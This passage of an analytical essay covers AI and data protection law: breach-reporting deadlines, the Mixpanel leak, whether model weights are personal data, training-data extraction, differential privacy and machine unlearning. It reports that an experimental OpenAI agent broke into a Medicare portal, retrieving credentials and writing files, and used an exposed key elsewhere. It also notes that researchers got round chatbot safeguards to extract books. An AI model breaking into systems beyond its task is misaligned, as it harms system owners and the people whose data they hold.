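The EU may soon relax the GDPR's part of this timetable. The Digital Omnibus would extend the deadline for notifying the authority from 72 to 96 hours. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would also raise the reporting threshold (LexBlog, 2025). Companies must now report a breach unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people, but under the proposal they would report only breaches likely to result in a high risk. The EDPB would prepare a common template, and companies would file several kinds of incident report through one platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The 72-hour rule still applied in August 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, 2026), and the package has not become law since.

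In the hypothetical theft, the change would only move the deadline from Thursday to Friday, because stealing a month of intimate chats clearly creates a high risk. The change matters more for small incidents. Suppose the intruder had copied only a list of 500 users' email addresses. The company would probably have to report this today, but probably not under the proposal, unless the list revealed something sensitive, such as who had signed up for a mental health service.

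Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* points out that the new threshold would match the existing one for telling the people affected. A company would then make one assessment instead of two, but regulators would no longer hear about minor breaches. Five small leaks from one developer in a year can reveal a badly run system before a large leak does. The longer deadline seems easier to defend than the higher threshold, because a day's delay loses little, while a regulator may never learn of an unreported breach.

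### A leak at an analytics firm

A breach in November 2025 shows how much data security depends on suppliers. Mixpanel, an analytics firm, tracked how people used the OpenAI website where software developers manage their API accounts. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and copied a dataset that included account holders' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. OpenAI said the attacker obtained no chats, passwords or payment details.

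Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but it handed over the affected dataset only on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel in its live services. Whether OpenAI was prompt depends on when it became aware of the breach. If Mixpanel's first warning made it reasonably certain that OpenAI's users were affected, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline had long passed by 26 November. If OpenAI learned from the warning only that something was wrong at Mixpanel, it announced the breach within a day of becoming aware of it.

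The leak created some security risk, though OpenAI lost nothing that its competitors would want. Attackers could use a list of people who build software on OpenAI's models to send those people convincing fake messages and steal their passwords.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing the model, which it did not intend to release and which lacked some of OpenAI's usual safeguards. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and found a way into the non-public part of the portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal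 files and credentials, and wrote files.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Its agents were also active on the websites of three other Australian bodies, where it is less clear that they broke in. At Victoria's health information agency, for example, they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI said that whether the agents should have had access depended on the agency's policies.

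The delay in reporting caused as much anger as the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which date the intrusion to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found it by reviewing old test runs, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August.

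OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. An inaccuracy in the resulting email weakens this explanation. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Victims most need to hear quickly about exposed credentials, because they can replace them. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). The GDPR has allowed breach reports in stages since it took effect in 2018.

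The government caused some of the delay. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard of it nine days after the email. The portal's operators had also missed the intrusion for nearly three months, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

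Existing breach laws fit this case badly. The GDPR would not have required a report even if the portal had been European, because aggregate statistics and system passwords need not relate to any identifiable person. If the model had copied patients' records, the duty to report would have fallen on the agency that held them, which did not know about the intrusion. Such laws rely on the victim to discover and report the breach, on the assumption that the intruder will stay silent. Here the intruder was a company with detailed logs and a public reputation, so it was in the best position to report.

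The Code of Practice comes closer to covering this breach, since act legal lists both cyberattacks and stolen weights under the five-day deadline. But the Code is European and the portal was Australian. It is also doubtful whether regulators would call the breach serious, or apply the Code to a model that OpenAI never meant to release. SB 53 would not have applied because nobody died or was injured.

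OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government accepted every recommendation of a review it had ordered, and plans a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines, and sets no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

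## Whether model weights are personal data

If the thieves in the hypothetical break-in at the San Francisco developer took only the weights, the GDPR's breach rules would apply only if weights are personal data. It also depends on this whether a developer that publishes a model's weights is disclosing information about people, and whether the GDPR requires it to protect the weights.

The case for treating weights as personal data goes like this:

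1. Information about an identifiable living person is personal data, in whatever form a company holds it.
2. People can recover some information of this kind from the weights of some models.
3. Somebody is reasonably likely to use the means of recovering it.
4. So those weights are personal data.

The first premise restates the GDPR's definition of personal data, and few people dispute it. Information still meets the definition when it is encoded so that only a machine can read it. The conclusion covers only some models, since a model trained on bacterial genomes, for example, does not relate to any person. By contrast, the EDPB says that a model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice cannot count as anonymous. Chatbots fall between these cases because they sometimes reveal training data, though their developers do not build them to do so.

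### Hamburg and the EDPB

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state regulator, challenges the second premise most directly. Its argument starts with tokens, the pieces into which software splits text before a model processes it. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". After training, the model contains numbers that, in some contexts, make "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he" ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). The regulator argues that these numbers describe the German language and provide no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

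The regulator contrasts model weights with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they exist to identify one device or one car and, through it, a person. Weights contain no such identifiers, so the regulator concludes that a company that merely stores a language model is not processing personal data. In its view, people can request access, correction or deletion only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

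The argument from tokens has the same weakness as OpenAI's claim that tokenisation protects privacy. A scanned letter on a hard disk is also stored as numbers, but it is still personal data because software can turn it back into a letter. The Hamburg regulator anticipates a version of this objection that compares training to encryption, and replies that no key exists that would restore all the training data. That is true, but the brother in the biopsy case has a complaint if somebody can recover his letter, even if nobody can recover the rest.

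Five months later, in December 2024, the EDPB declined to give one answer for all models. It considers that information from training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in mathematical form. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely, for every person in the data:

- that somebody extracts the person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
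- that somebody obtains it by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment covers every means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model.

The developer has to supply the evidence. It should document how it chose and filtered its sources, which training methods it used to limit memorisation, and how the model stood up to known attacks such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. The EDPB warns that good results show resistance only to the attacks tested. Filters on a chatbot's answers do little to meet the first half of the test, because somebody who has the weights can run the model without them. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures work, it may find a breach of the accountability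 principle.

The EDPB's view has more influence than Hamburg's paper, which the regulator published to stimulate debate. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, took the EDPB's position as the starting point for its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). In California, a bill by the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan became law in 2024, and under it personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. She called it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

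The Hamburg regulator also argues that a model's output may match its training data by coincidence, and that only someone who has the training data can check. This argument is harder to dismiss than its first, but researchers have since found ways to test for coincidence.

### What researchers have recovered from models

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model reproduces text that it has never seen. They used OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 10 or 50 tokens. Half of the passages came from its training data. The other half came from articles written after that data was final, so the model could not have memorised them.

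When the researchers asked for 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but also 1.84% of unseen passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore no better than ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

So Hamburg is right about short, predictable strings. A model that writes "Müller" after "Mia", or completes a common phrase, may hold no information about any particular person. A phone number is also short, but nobody could guess it, so a model that readily completes one has very probably memorised it. The point about checking is also weaker than it seems, because an investigator who suspects that a text was in the training data can compare it with similar text that certainly was not, without having the training data itself.

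Cooper and colleagues tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published. They calculated how likely the model was to produce each 50-token passage given the preceding 50 tokens. As a control, they paired each book with a newer one by the same author, published too late for the model to have trained on it. They counted a passage as memorised if the model was more likely to produce it than every passage in the newer book, excluding older texts that the newer book quoted. For one book, *Killer Instinct*, they found effectively no memorisation.

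Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. All four had safeguards, and the researchers could only type prompts and read the replies. They had to get round the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book when asked.

| Model | Book | Measure | Result |
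|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *The Da Vinci Code* | Share memorised | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *The Da Vinci Code* | Share likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *The Hunger Games* | Share memorised | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *We Were Eight Years in Power* | Share memorised | 31.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Share recovered nearly word for word | 95.8% |
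| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Share recovered nearly word for word | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Share recovered nearly word for word | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Share recovered nearly word for word | 4.0% |

The chatbot figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the researchers' attempts on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. The companies have since released many newer models.

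The gap between 68.5% and 12.3% matters legally because the most weakly memorised passages are hardly recoverable by "means reasonably likely to be used". The model was more likely to produce them than chance would explain, but the probability was still so low that nobody would ever see them. At the highest threshold the researchers used, a probability of one in 10²¹, a machine making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of producing the passage once. However, somebody with the weights can test a guess, such as a name followed by a diagnosis, by calculating directly whether the model gives it a suspiciously high probability.

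These results undermine Hamburg's claim that a model retains only general patterns, because general patterns of English would not reproduce most of a Harry Potter novel. Ahmed and colleagues cite *GEMA v OpenAI*, in which a German court reached a similar conclusion in copyright law, holding that works memorised in a model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote, and it does not bind data protection regulators.

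But popular novels are a poor guide to private letters, because extracts from the novels appear all over the web, whereas the biopsy letter may have entered the training data once. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position on this basis, arguing that a language model contains only the few pieces of personal data that occurred often in its training. However, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including text that appeared in only one training document. Nobody has published the rate at which private individuals' data can be extracted from a current frontier model.

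The rate may not matter much for classification. The EDPB's test applies to every person in the data, so a model that fails it for one person is not anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), the GDPR likewise covers the whole of a mixed dataset if the holder cannot treat the personal and anonymous parts separately. Nobody can reliably remove the weights that encode one person's diagnosis from a model, so a few memorised details can bring the entire model under the GDPR. The rate does affect how much harm a leak would do.

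The draft also limits what counts as recovery. A model may have learned from thousands of medical texts that certain symptoms usually mean a certain disease, and so correctly guess the brother's diagnosis without having been trained on his letter. The EDPB would not take that guess alone as evidence that the model contains his data. It suggests making the same inference from two versions of the data, one produced with the person's records and one without. If the inference is equally accurate both times, it comes from general knowledge.

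### The same weights in different hands

The third premise refers to means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, and the answer can depend on who that is. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in a September 2025 case. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some of the people who had commented complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed.

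According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *EDPS v SRB*, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), coded data is not personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments in the case stayed personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but might not be personal data for Deloitte. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because the duty to inform arises when the data is collected and depends on what the collector knows.

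Under the full judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, the comments are not personal data for Deloitte if it can neither undo the coding nor identify the authors by cross-checking the comments with other information. If Deloitte passed the comments to somebody who could identify the authors, the comments would be personal data for that recipient and for the transfer. The court also reasoned, on practical grounds, that a company with no way of identifying people cannot carry out duties such as informing them. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but it defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

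In *When data relate to us*, the digital rights group EDRi reads the judgment differently, taking it to mean that identifiability depends on "what anyone could reasonably do with the information". This is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. EDRi is more convincing when it points out that coding alone does not take data outside the GDPR.

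Suppose a developer has trained a model on the woman's chat, and the model reproduces her brother's name and diagnosis when somebody types the opening lines of his letter. The developer, its business customers and a thief might all have copies of the same weights.

The developer has the weights, the staff to test them and probably the original chat, so the weights are personal data in its hands. They would still be personal data after it deleted the chat if it could find the opening lines elsewhere or get the details out with other prompts. Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation that handles data on another's behalf takes the other's perspective on whether the data is personal. A cloud company that stored the weights for the developer would therefore be a processor with its own legal duties, even if it could never identify anyone.

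A customer that reaches the model through an API does not hold the weights and is responsible only for what it enters and how it uses the replies. If a customer licenses the model and runs it on its own servers for its own purposes, whether the weights are personal data is judged from that customer's position. A logistics firm that uses the model to draft invoices has no copy of the letter and no realistic way to get one, so the weights may well be anonymous for that firm. It should base its case on this lack of access, because the EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motive, which can change. The hospital that wrote the letter could run the same model and prompt it with the opening lines it has on file, so the weights may not be anonymous for the hospital.

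VISCHER describes the prompt as the key to data that a model holds in coded form, which fits this example well. The SRB ruling helps holders of weights less than holders of coded comments because this key is harder to keep secret than the SRB's, which was a table that one agency could keep to itself. The key to a memorised letter is any text close enough to its beginning, and the brother's relatives, doctors and insurer may all have that.

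Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without output filters, query limits or logs. The EDPB normally disregards illegal means of identification because it assumes that people obey the law, but it considers them when there is evidence of a concrete risk, for example when similar data has been stolen before or is poorly protected. Its list of potentially relevant actors includes rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. A thief could also prompt the model with names from medical records stolen elsewhere. Whether the weights would be personal data under the GDPR in a thief's hands affects the companies they might be stolen from.

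The Hamburg regulator would still reject the third premise for everybody in this example, because it considers extraction a disproportionate effort that may also be illegal in Germany. It discusses an experiment in which an attack on personal details cost about $200 for 25 million queries, but objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' expertise, their time and the nine terabytes of text they needed for checking. That objection was fair in 2024, but the EDPB now expects AI agents to make such attacks even faster and cheaper, and a holder has to reassess its position as that happens. Terms of service that forbid extraction don't settle the matter either, since the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition.

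Under this approach, two firms with identical files can have different duties, and the brother cannot tell which of them owes him anything. Still, it seems better than making a logistics firm responsible for a letter it could never find.

### Differential privacy

A developer could avoid much of this argument by training a model that depends very little on any one record. Differential privacy is a training method that guarantees this mathematically. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record missing. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of models that it might produce,

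Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) caps how much one record can change the odds of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the cap fails. The formula uses the same comparison that the EDPB suggests for inferences, with and without one person's records, but the guarantee holds before anyone runs a test.

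Ordinary training calculates an adjustment to the weights from each text in a batch, then applies the average. Differentially private training first caps the size of each text's adjustment to limit its influence. It then adds random noise to the total and keeps a running total of the privacy lost at each step. The noise hides the effect of any single text, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of texts share.

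Suppose that ε is 2 and an attacker wants to know whether the biopsy letter was in the training data. Before seeing the model, the attacker puts the odds at 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of getting this model if the letter was included, divided by the probability of getting it if the letter was left out. Ignoring δ, the formula limits this ratio of probabilities to e², or about 7.39. The odds can therefore rise to at most 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 88%.

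The protection is stronger than a ceiling of 88% may suggest, because that figure is a worst case that holds even against an attacker who knows everything else in the dataset. The ceiling also depends on the attacker's initial suspicion. An attacker who began at 1 in 1,000 could reach at most about 0.7%.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch in this way. The guarantee, with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google's researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages and detected no memorisation.

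The guarantee covers extraction as well as membership. A model that was not trained on a given passage might produce it once in 10²¹ attempts, the highest threshold in the book experiments. If that passage appeared in one of VaultGemma's training sequences, the chance that VaultGemma would produce it within 100,000 attempts is at most about one in nine billion. Nearly all of that bound comes from δ.

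The guarantee applies to each sequence, but the GDPR protects people, and a person's details can appear in many sequences. If the brother's diagnosis were in five of them, because he had also written about it on a forum and a fundraising page, the cap on the odds would be e¹⁰ instead of e². An attacker who started at even odds could then reach more than 99.99%, so the brother would have almost no guaranteed protection. A model is also most likely to memorise details that recur. A guarantee for each person, covering all the text about them, would match the law better, but a developer that scrapes the web cannot tell which sequences concern the same person.

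The noise also makes the model less accurate. Google put VaultGemma's performance at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier, such as the largest version of GPT-2. It answered about 11% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size. Some of this loss is intended, because the method limits what a model can learn from a small number of texts, and many trivia answers appear in few texts. A company that competes on capability is unlikely to accept such a loss across its whole training run. It could apply the method only when fine-tuning on user chats, which would protect the people in the chats but not the people in scraped text.

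The EDPB singles out privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy as crucial evidence for a developer's claim that its model is anonymous. But it has never said which value of ε makes the likelihood of extraction insignificant, or whether a guarantee for each sequence is enough. A developer could follow VaultGemma's method and still not know whether a regulator would accept the claim.

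### Theft, open release and the duty to secure weights

If a developer's weights contain personal data, a thief who copies them causes a personal data breach. The developer then has to notify its data protection authority by the same deadline as for stolen chats, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Reporting is safer than relying on that exception, which will tempt developers because the thief is probably after the model's abilities rather than the people in its training data. The thief can still run extraction attacks in private for as long as they like, and may sell copies to others with different interests. The developer cannot show that the model memorised nothing harmful, though it could hardly say in its report how many people are affected or who they are.

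Theft can also change whether model weights count as personal data. Suppose a developer convinced a regulator that its model was anonymous because outsiders could reach it only through a filtered API. That reasoning fails once a thief has the weights. Under the EDPB's draft, if an assessment relied on keeping something confidential and an incident exposes it, the organisation must reassess and determine whether the GDPR's breach duties apply. A company could therefore suffer a personal data breach involving a file that it had reasonably not treated as personal data.

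A developer that publishes weights deliberately gives everybody direct access to the same file, and downloaders can remove any filters that came with it. The EDPB accepts that an internal model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one, because an unknown number of people will try unknown methods on the public model. The developer also cannot assume that these people have only ordinary skills. In an earlier case about a press release that did not name its subject, the EU Court of Justice asked whether investigative journalists, who are better at research than most readers, could identify the person. The researchers who extract books from Llama are the equivalent for a published model.

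Under the EDPB's approach, publishing weights that contain recoverable personal data discloses that data to the whole world, which requires a lawful basis like any other use of it. A developer relying on legitimate interest must weigh the benefits of open models against a disclosure it can never take back. Under Hamburg's approach, the release raises no data protection question. The EDPB has so far left decisions on individual models to national regulators, so a developer that publishes weights in Europe risks one of them disagreeing with its assessment.

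The classification also affects security. If the weights are personal data, Article 32 of the GDPR applies to them, though for most models it requires far less than RAND does. If the weights are anonymous only because few people can access them, their anonymity depends on security. The EDPB gives the example of a media company that plans to share stripped-down data with a public authority. The company's network protection is out of date, so hackers who intercepted the data could also break into its servers and get the information that identifies people. The company must upgrade its security before it can test again whether the data is anonymous.

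A developer in that position cannot treat relaxing access controls as a purely commercial decision, because doing so could bring the weights back under the GDPR. Only a model that would be anonymous even if stolen is free of both duties. The two regulators differ less in practice than in theory. The Hamburg regulator, which maintains that the weights contain no personal data, still tells organisations that host a model to use the developer's safeguards against extraction and add filters of their own. The difference is that, on the EDPB's view, a regulator could fine a company for protecting the weights poorly.

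## Deleting a person's data from a trained model

If a model's weights can contain personal data, people may have a right to get their data removed. Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, lets a person require a controller to delete their data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. In February 2026 the EDPB called erasure one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights.

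Suppose the brother whose biopsy letter went into a training run asks the developer to delete it. The developer could do any of four things and call each of them deletion:

| What the developer does | What this achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the letter from the stored training corpus | Nobody can read or steal it there | The developer's existing models |
| Keeps the letter out of the next training run | Later models learn nothing from it | The developer's existing models |
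| Stops the model from reproducing it | Users of the service do not see it | The information in the weights |
| Removes its influence on the weights | Nobody can recover it from the new version | Copies of the old version |

### What the right to erasure covers

Few people dispute that Article 17 applies to the stored corpus. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) treats a training dataset much like any other large dataset. It is again hard to find the person in the data, so they may have to supply a username, a web address or, in the brother's case, the letter. Deleting the letter from the corpus also keeps it out of the next training run, unless a crawler finds another copy. CNIL therefore encourages lists of people whose data developers should not collect, similar to the blocklist OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators.

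Article 17 applies to the model itself only if the model is not anonymous. CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally are not anonymous. Lawyers disagree about how much the developer has to do, and *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the opposing views. The legal scholar Bjørn Aslak Juliussen and two co-authors argue that only full retraining comes with a proven guarantee of deletion, so Article 17 entitles people to demand it. CNIL instead weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost to the developer.

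CNIL illustrates this with two cases. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a language model that accurately describes their public role. Retraining is very expensive, so the developer "may in principle" reject the request. In the second, an insurance model reveals how much a person received for a claim, and the developer must in principle propose a solution. The brother's case is closer to the second, because a diagnosis is sensitive and he has no public role.

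CNIL's approach is more realistic, since no developer could repeat a training run for each request. But it weakens the right to erasure as models become more expensive, so the companies that trained on the most people's data can most easily justify refusing. CNIL tries to limit this by warning that requests a developer may refuse today could succeed once unlearning methods improve.

The EDPB's 2024 opinion does not settle the disagreement. It lists techniques for removing or suppressing personal data after training as safeguards that go beyond what the law requires and can help a developer pass the balancing test for legitimate interest. The EDPB also suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can object while their data is still easy to delete. This is probably the most useful measure for people who know that a developer has their data,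 but it doesn't help people who don't know.

The brother also has to show that the model holds his data. CNIL suggests that people supply prompts that reveal it, so he could type the opening lines of his letter and see whether the model completes them. If it does not, the developer may say it cannot identify him in the model. Graßhoff and colleagues rightly fear that this answer could become a loophole, because the developer has much better tools for testing the model than he does.

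### Retraining all or part of a model

The most reliable way to remove the letter's influence is to delete it from the corpus and train the model again from scratch. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines an unlearning method as successful if it could produce the same models, each with the same probability, as training without the deleted data. The definition refers to probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce different weights. For the same reason, nobody can confirm a deletion by inspecting the weights alone, and the best evidence is the developer's record of how it trained the new model.

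A developer that saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, can shorten the work by restarting from the last one made before the model saw the letter. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) calculated how much training would have to be repeated for a model that reads its data once. Deleting one record at a random position means repeating about half the run on average. Deleting 20 scattered records means repeating about 95%, because training has to restart before the earliest one.

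Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, which trains a model in separable parts:

1. The developer divides the data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange nothing.
3. Within each shard it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. When a user asks something, all the models answer and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
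5. When somebody requests deletion, the developer removes the record and retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the checkpoint before the relevant slice.

Suppose a full training run costs $100 million, cost is proportional to the amount of data, and the developer uses 20 equal shards. Leaving slices aside, deleting one letter costs $5 million instead of $100 million. But a developer would normally handle requests in batches, and CNIL accepts periodic retraining for this purpose. The requests then fall into different shards. If K people each ask to have one randomly placed record deleted, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95^K).

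| Requests handled together | Cost of full retraining | Expected shards to retrain | Expected cost with shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 1 | $5 million |
| 20 | $100 million | 12.8 | $64 million |
| 60 | $100 million | 19.1 | $95 million |

Sixty requests is a small number for a chatbot with millions of users. The table matches Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. They suggest reducing the problem by grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted. For example, a developer could give user chats their own shards, so that deleting a chat would not require retraining on books and web pages.

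Sharding can also make a model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues, using 20 shards of 50 slices each, handled eight deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photos whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

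Newer experiments show the same trade-off. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard of a forestry dataset from 3.4 seconds to 0.026 seconds, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. The accuracy loss is small for the time saved, but this model trains in seconds. *IDSISA* (2026) tries to recover the lost accuracy by having the models for different shards learn from each other. This can carry a record's influence from one shard to another, so the developer has to retrain the model for every shard that the influence might have reached.

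For a frontier language model, 20 shards would mean 20 models, each trained on 5% of the corpus, and the developer would have to run all of them for every reply. Unsurprisingly, researchers mainly apply such methods to the further training of an existing model, not to pre-training, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). If the biopsy letter reached the developer through a chat that it used only for fine-tuning, sharding could be practical. If a crawler found the letter on a website, the developer would probably have to choose between full retraining and a weaker method.

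### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning alters the finished model instead of training a new one. In its simplest form, gradient ascent, the developer runs the model on the letter, calculates the adjustment to the weights that would make it better at predicting the text, and applies the opposite adjustment. Too much of this damages the model's other abilities, so most versions also train the model to keep performing well on a sample of ordinary text. Another method trains the model to say that it doesn't know when asked about the letter. These methods require far less computation than retraining, but they do not guarantee that the information is gone.

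Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five such methods. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and trained two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, until the models had memorised every detail. They then used each method to make the models forget some of the details, and tried to recover those details.

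One version of gradient ascent seemed to work perfectly on postcodes, since the model answered questions about them with nonsense. But the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcode information by always picking the letter or digit that the model rated least likely. Gradient ascent had pushed the correct answers to the bottom of the model's ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top.

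The method that taught the model to refuse did little better. On an error score where 0% means that every answer is right, the model scored 82% for years of birth when simply asked, but 3% when it could choose only among digits that could form a plausible year. For social insurance numbers, the score fell from 53% to 33%, so some of that information stayed hidden. Negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, resisted these simple attacks better, but a wider search through the model's most likely answers still came closer to the truth than random guessing.

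As a control, Hu and colleagues trained a model without the details that the other models were supposed to forget. The same attack on this model did no better than chance, which is good evidence that the recovered details came from traces in the other models' weights. But the experiment was small, with only five people in the postcode test, and the models had learned the details far more thoroughly than a model would learn a letter that appeared once in its training data. The attack also required the model's internal probabilities, which are available to someone who steals the model or downloads an open one, but not to an ordinary chatbot user.

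Further training can also restore forgotten information. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says this happens because existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity it uses to process text. A little more training reverses such changes. The paper proposes changing the minor components instead, and reports that much less knowledge came back in tests on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and a set of facts about years. This approach may also help with personal data, but it would need to be tested on that.

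Unlearning can expose the person who asked for it. Graßhoff and colleagues cite experiments in which an attacker reconstructed the deleted data by comparing the model before and after unlearning. If a developer publishes both versions of an open model, anyone can attempt this attack.

The developer also has to deal with copies of the model. If it gave the model to particular customers, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell them about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and CNIL expects it to send them an updated version. If it published the weights, Article 17 requires only reasonable steps to inform others. Meta's Llama models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and people have built other models from them, so the brother's request would affect very few of the copies.

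### Filters

A filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself. For example, it could block a reply that contains the brother's name next to a diagnosis. CNIL accepts filters when retraining is disproportionate, or while a person waits for the next training run, if the developer can show that the filters are effective and hard to bypass. CNIL normally allows a developer one month to answer a request, or up to three if the request is complex, so a filter may be the only measure ready in time.

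But a filter does not erase any data from the model, and how much it helps the brother depends on how secure the weights are. It is therefore much more useful for a well-guarded commercial model than for an open-weight one.

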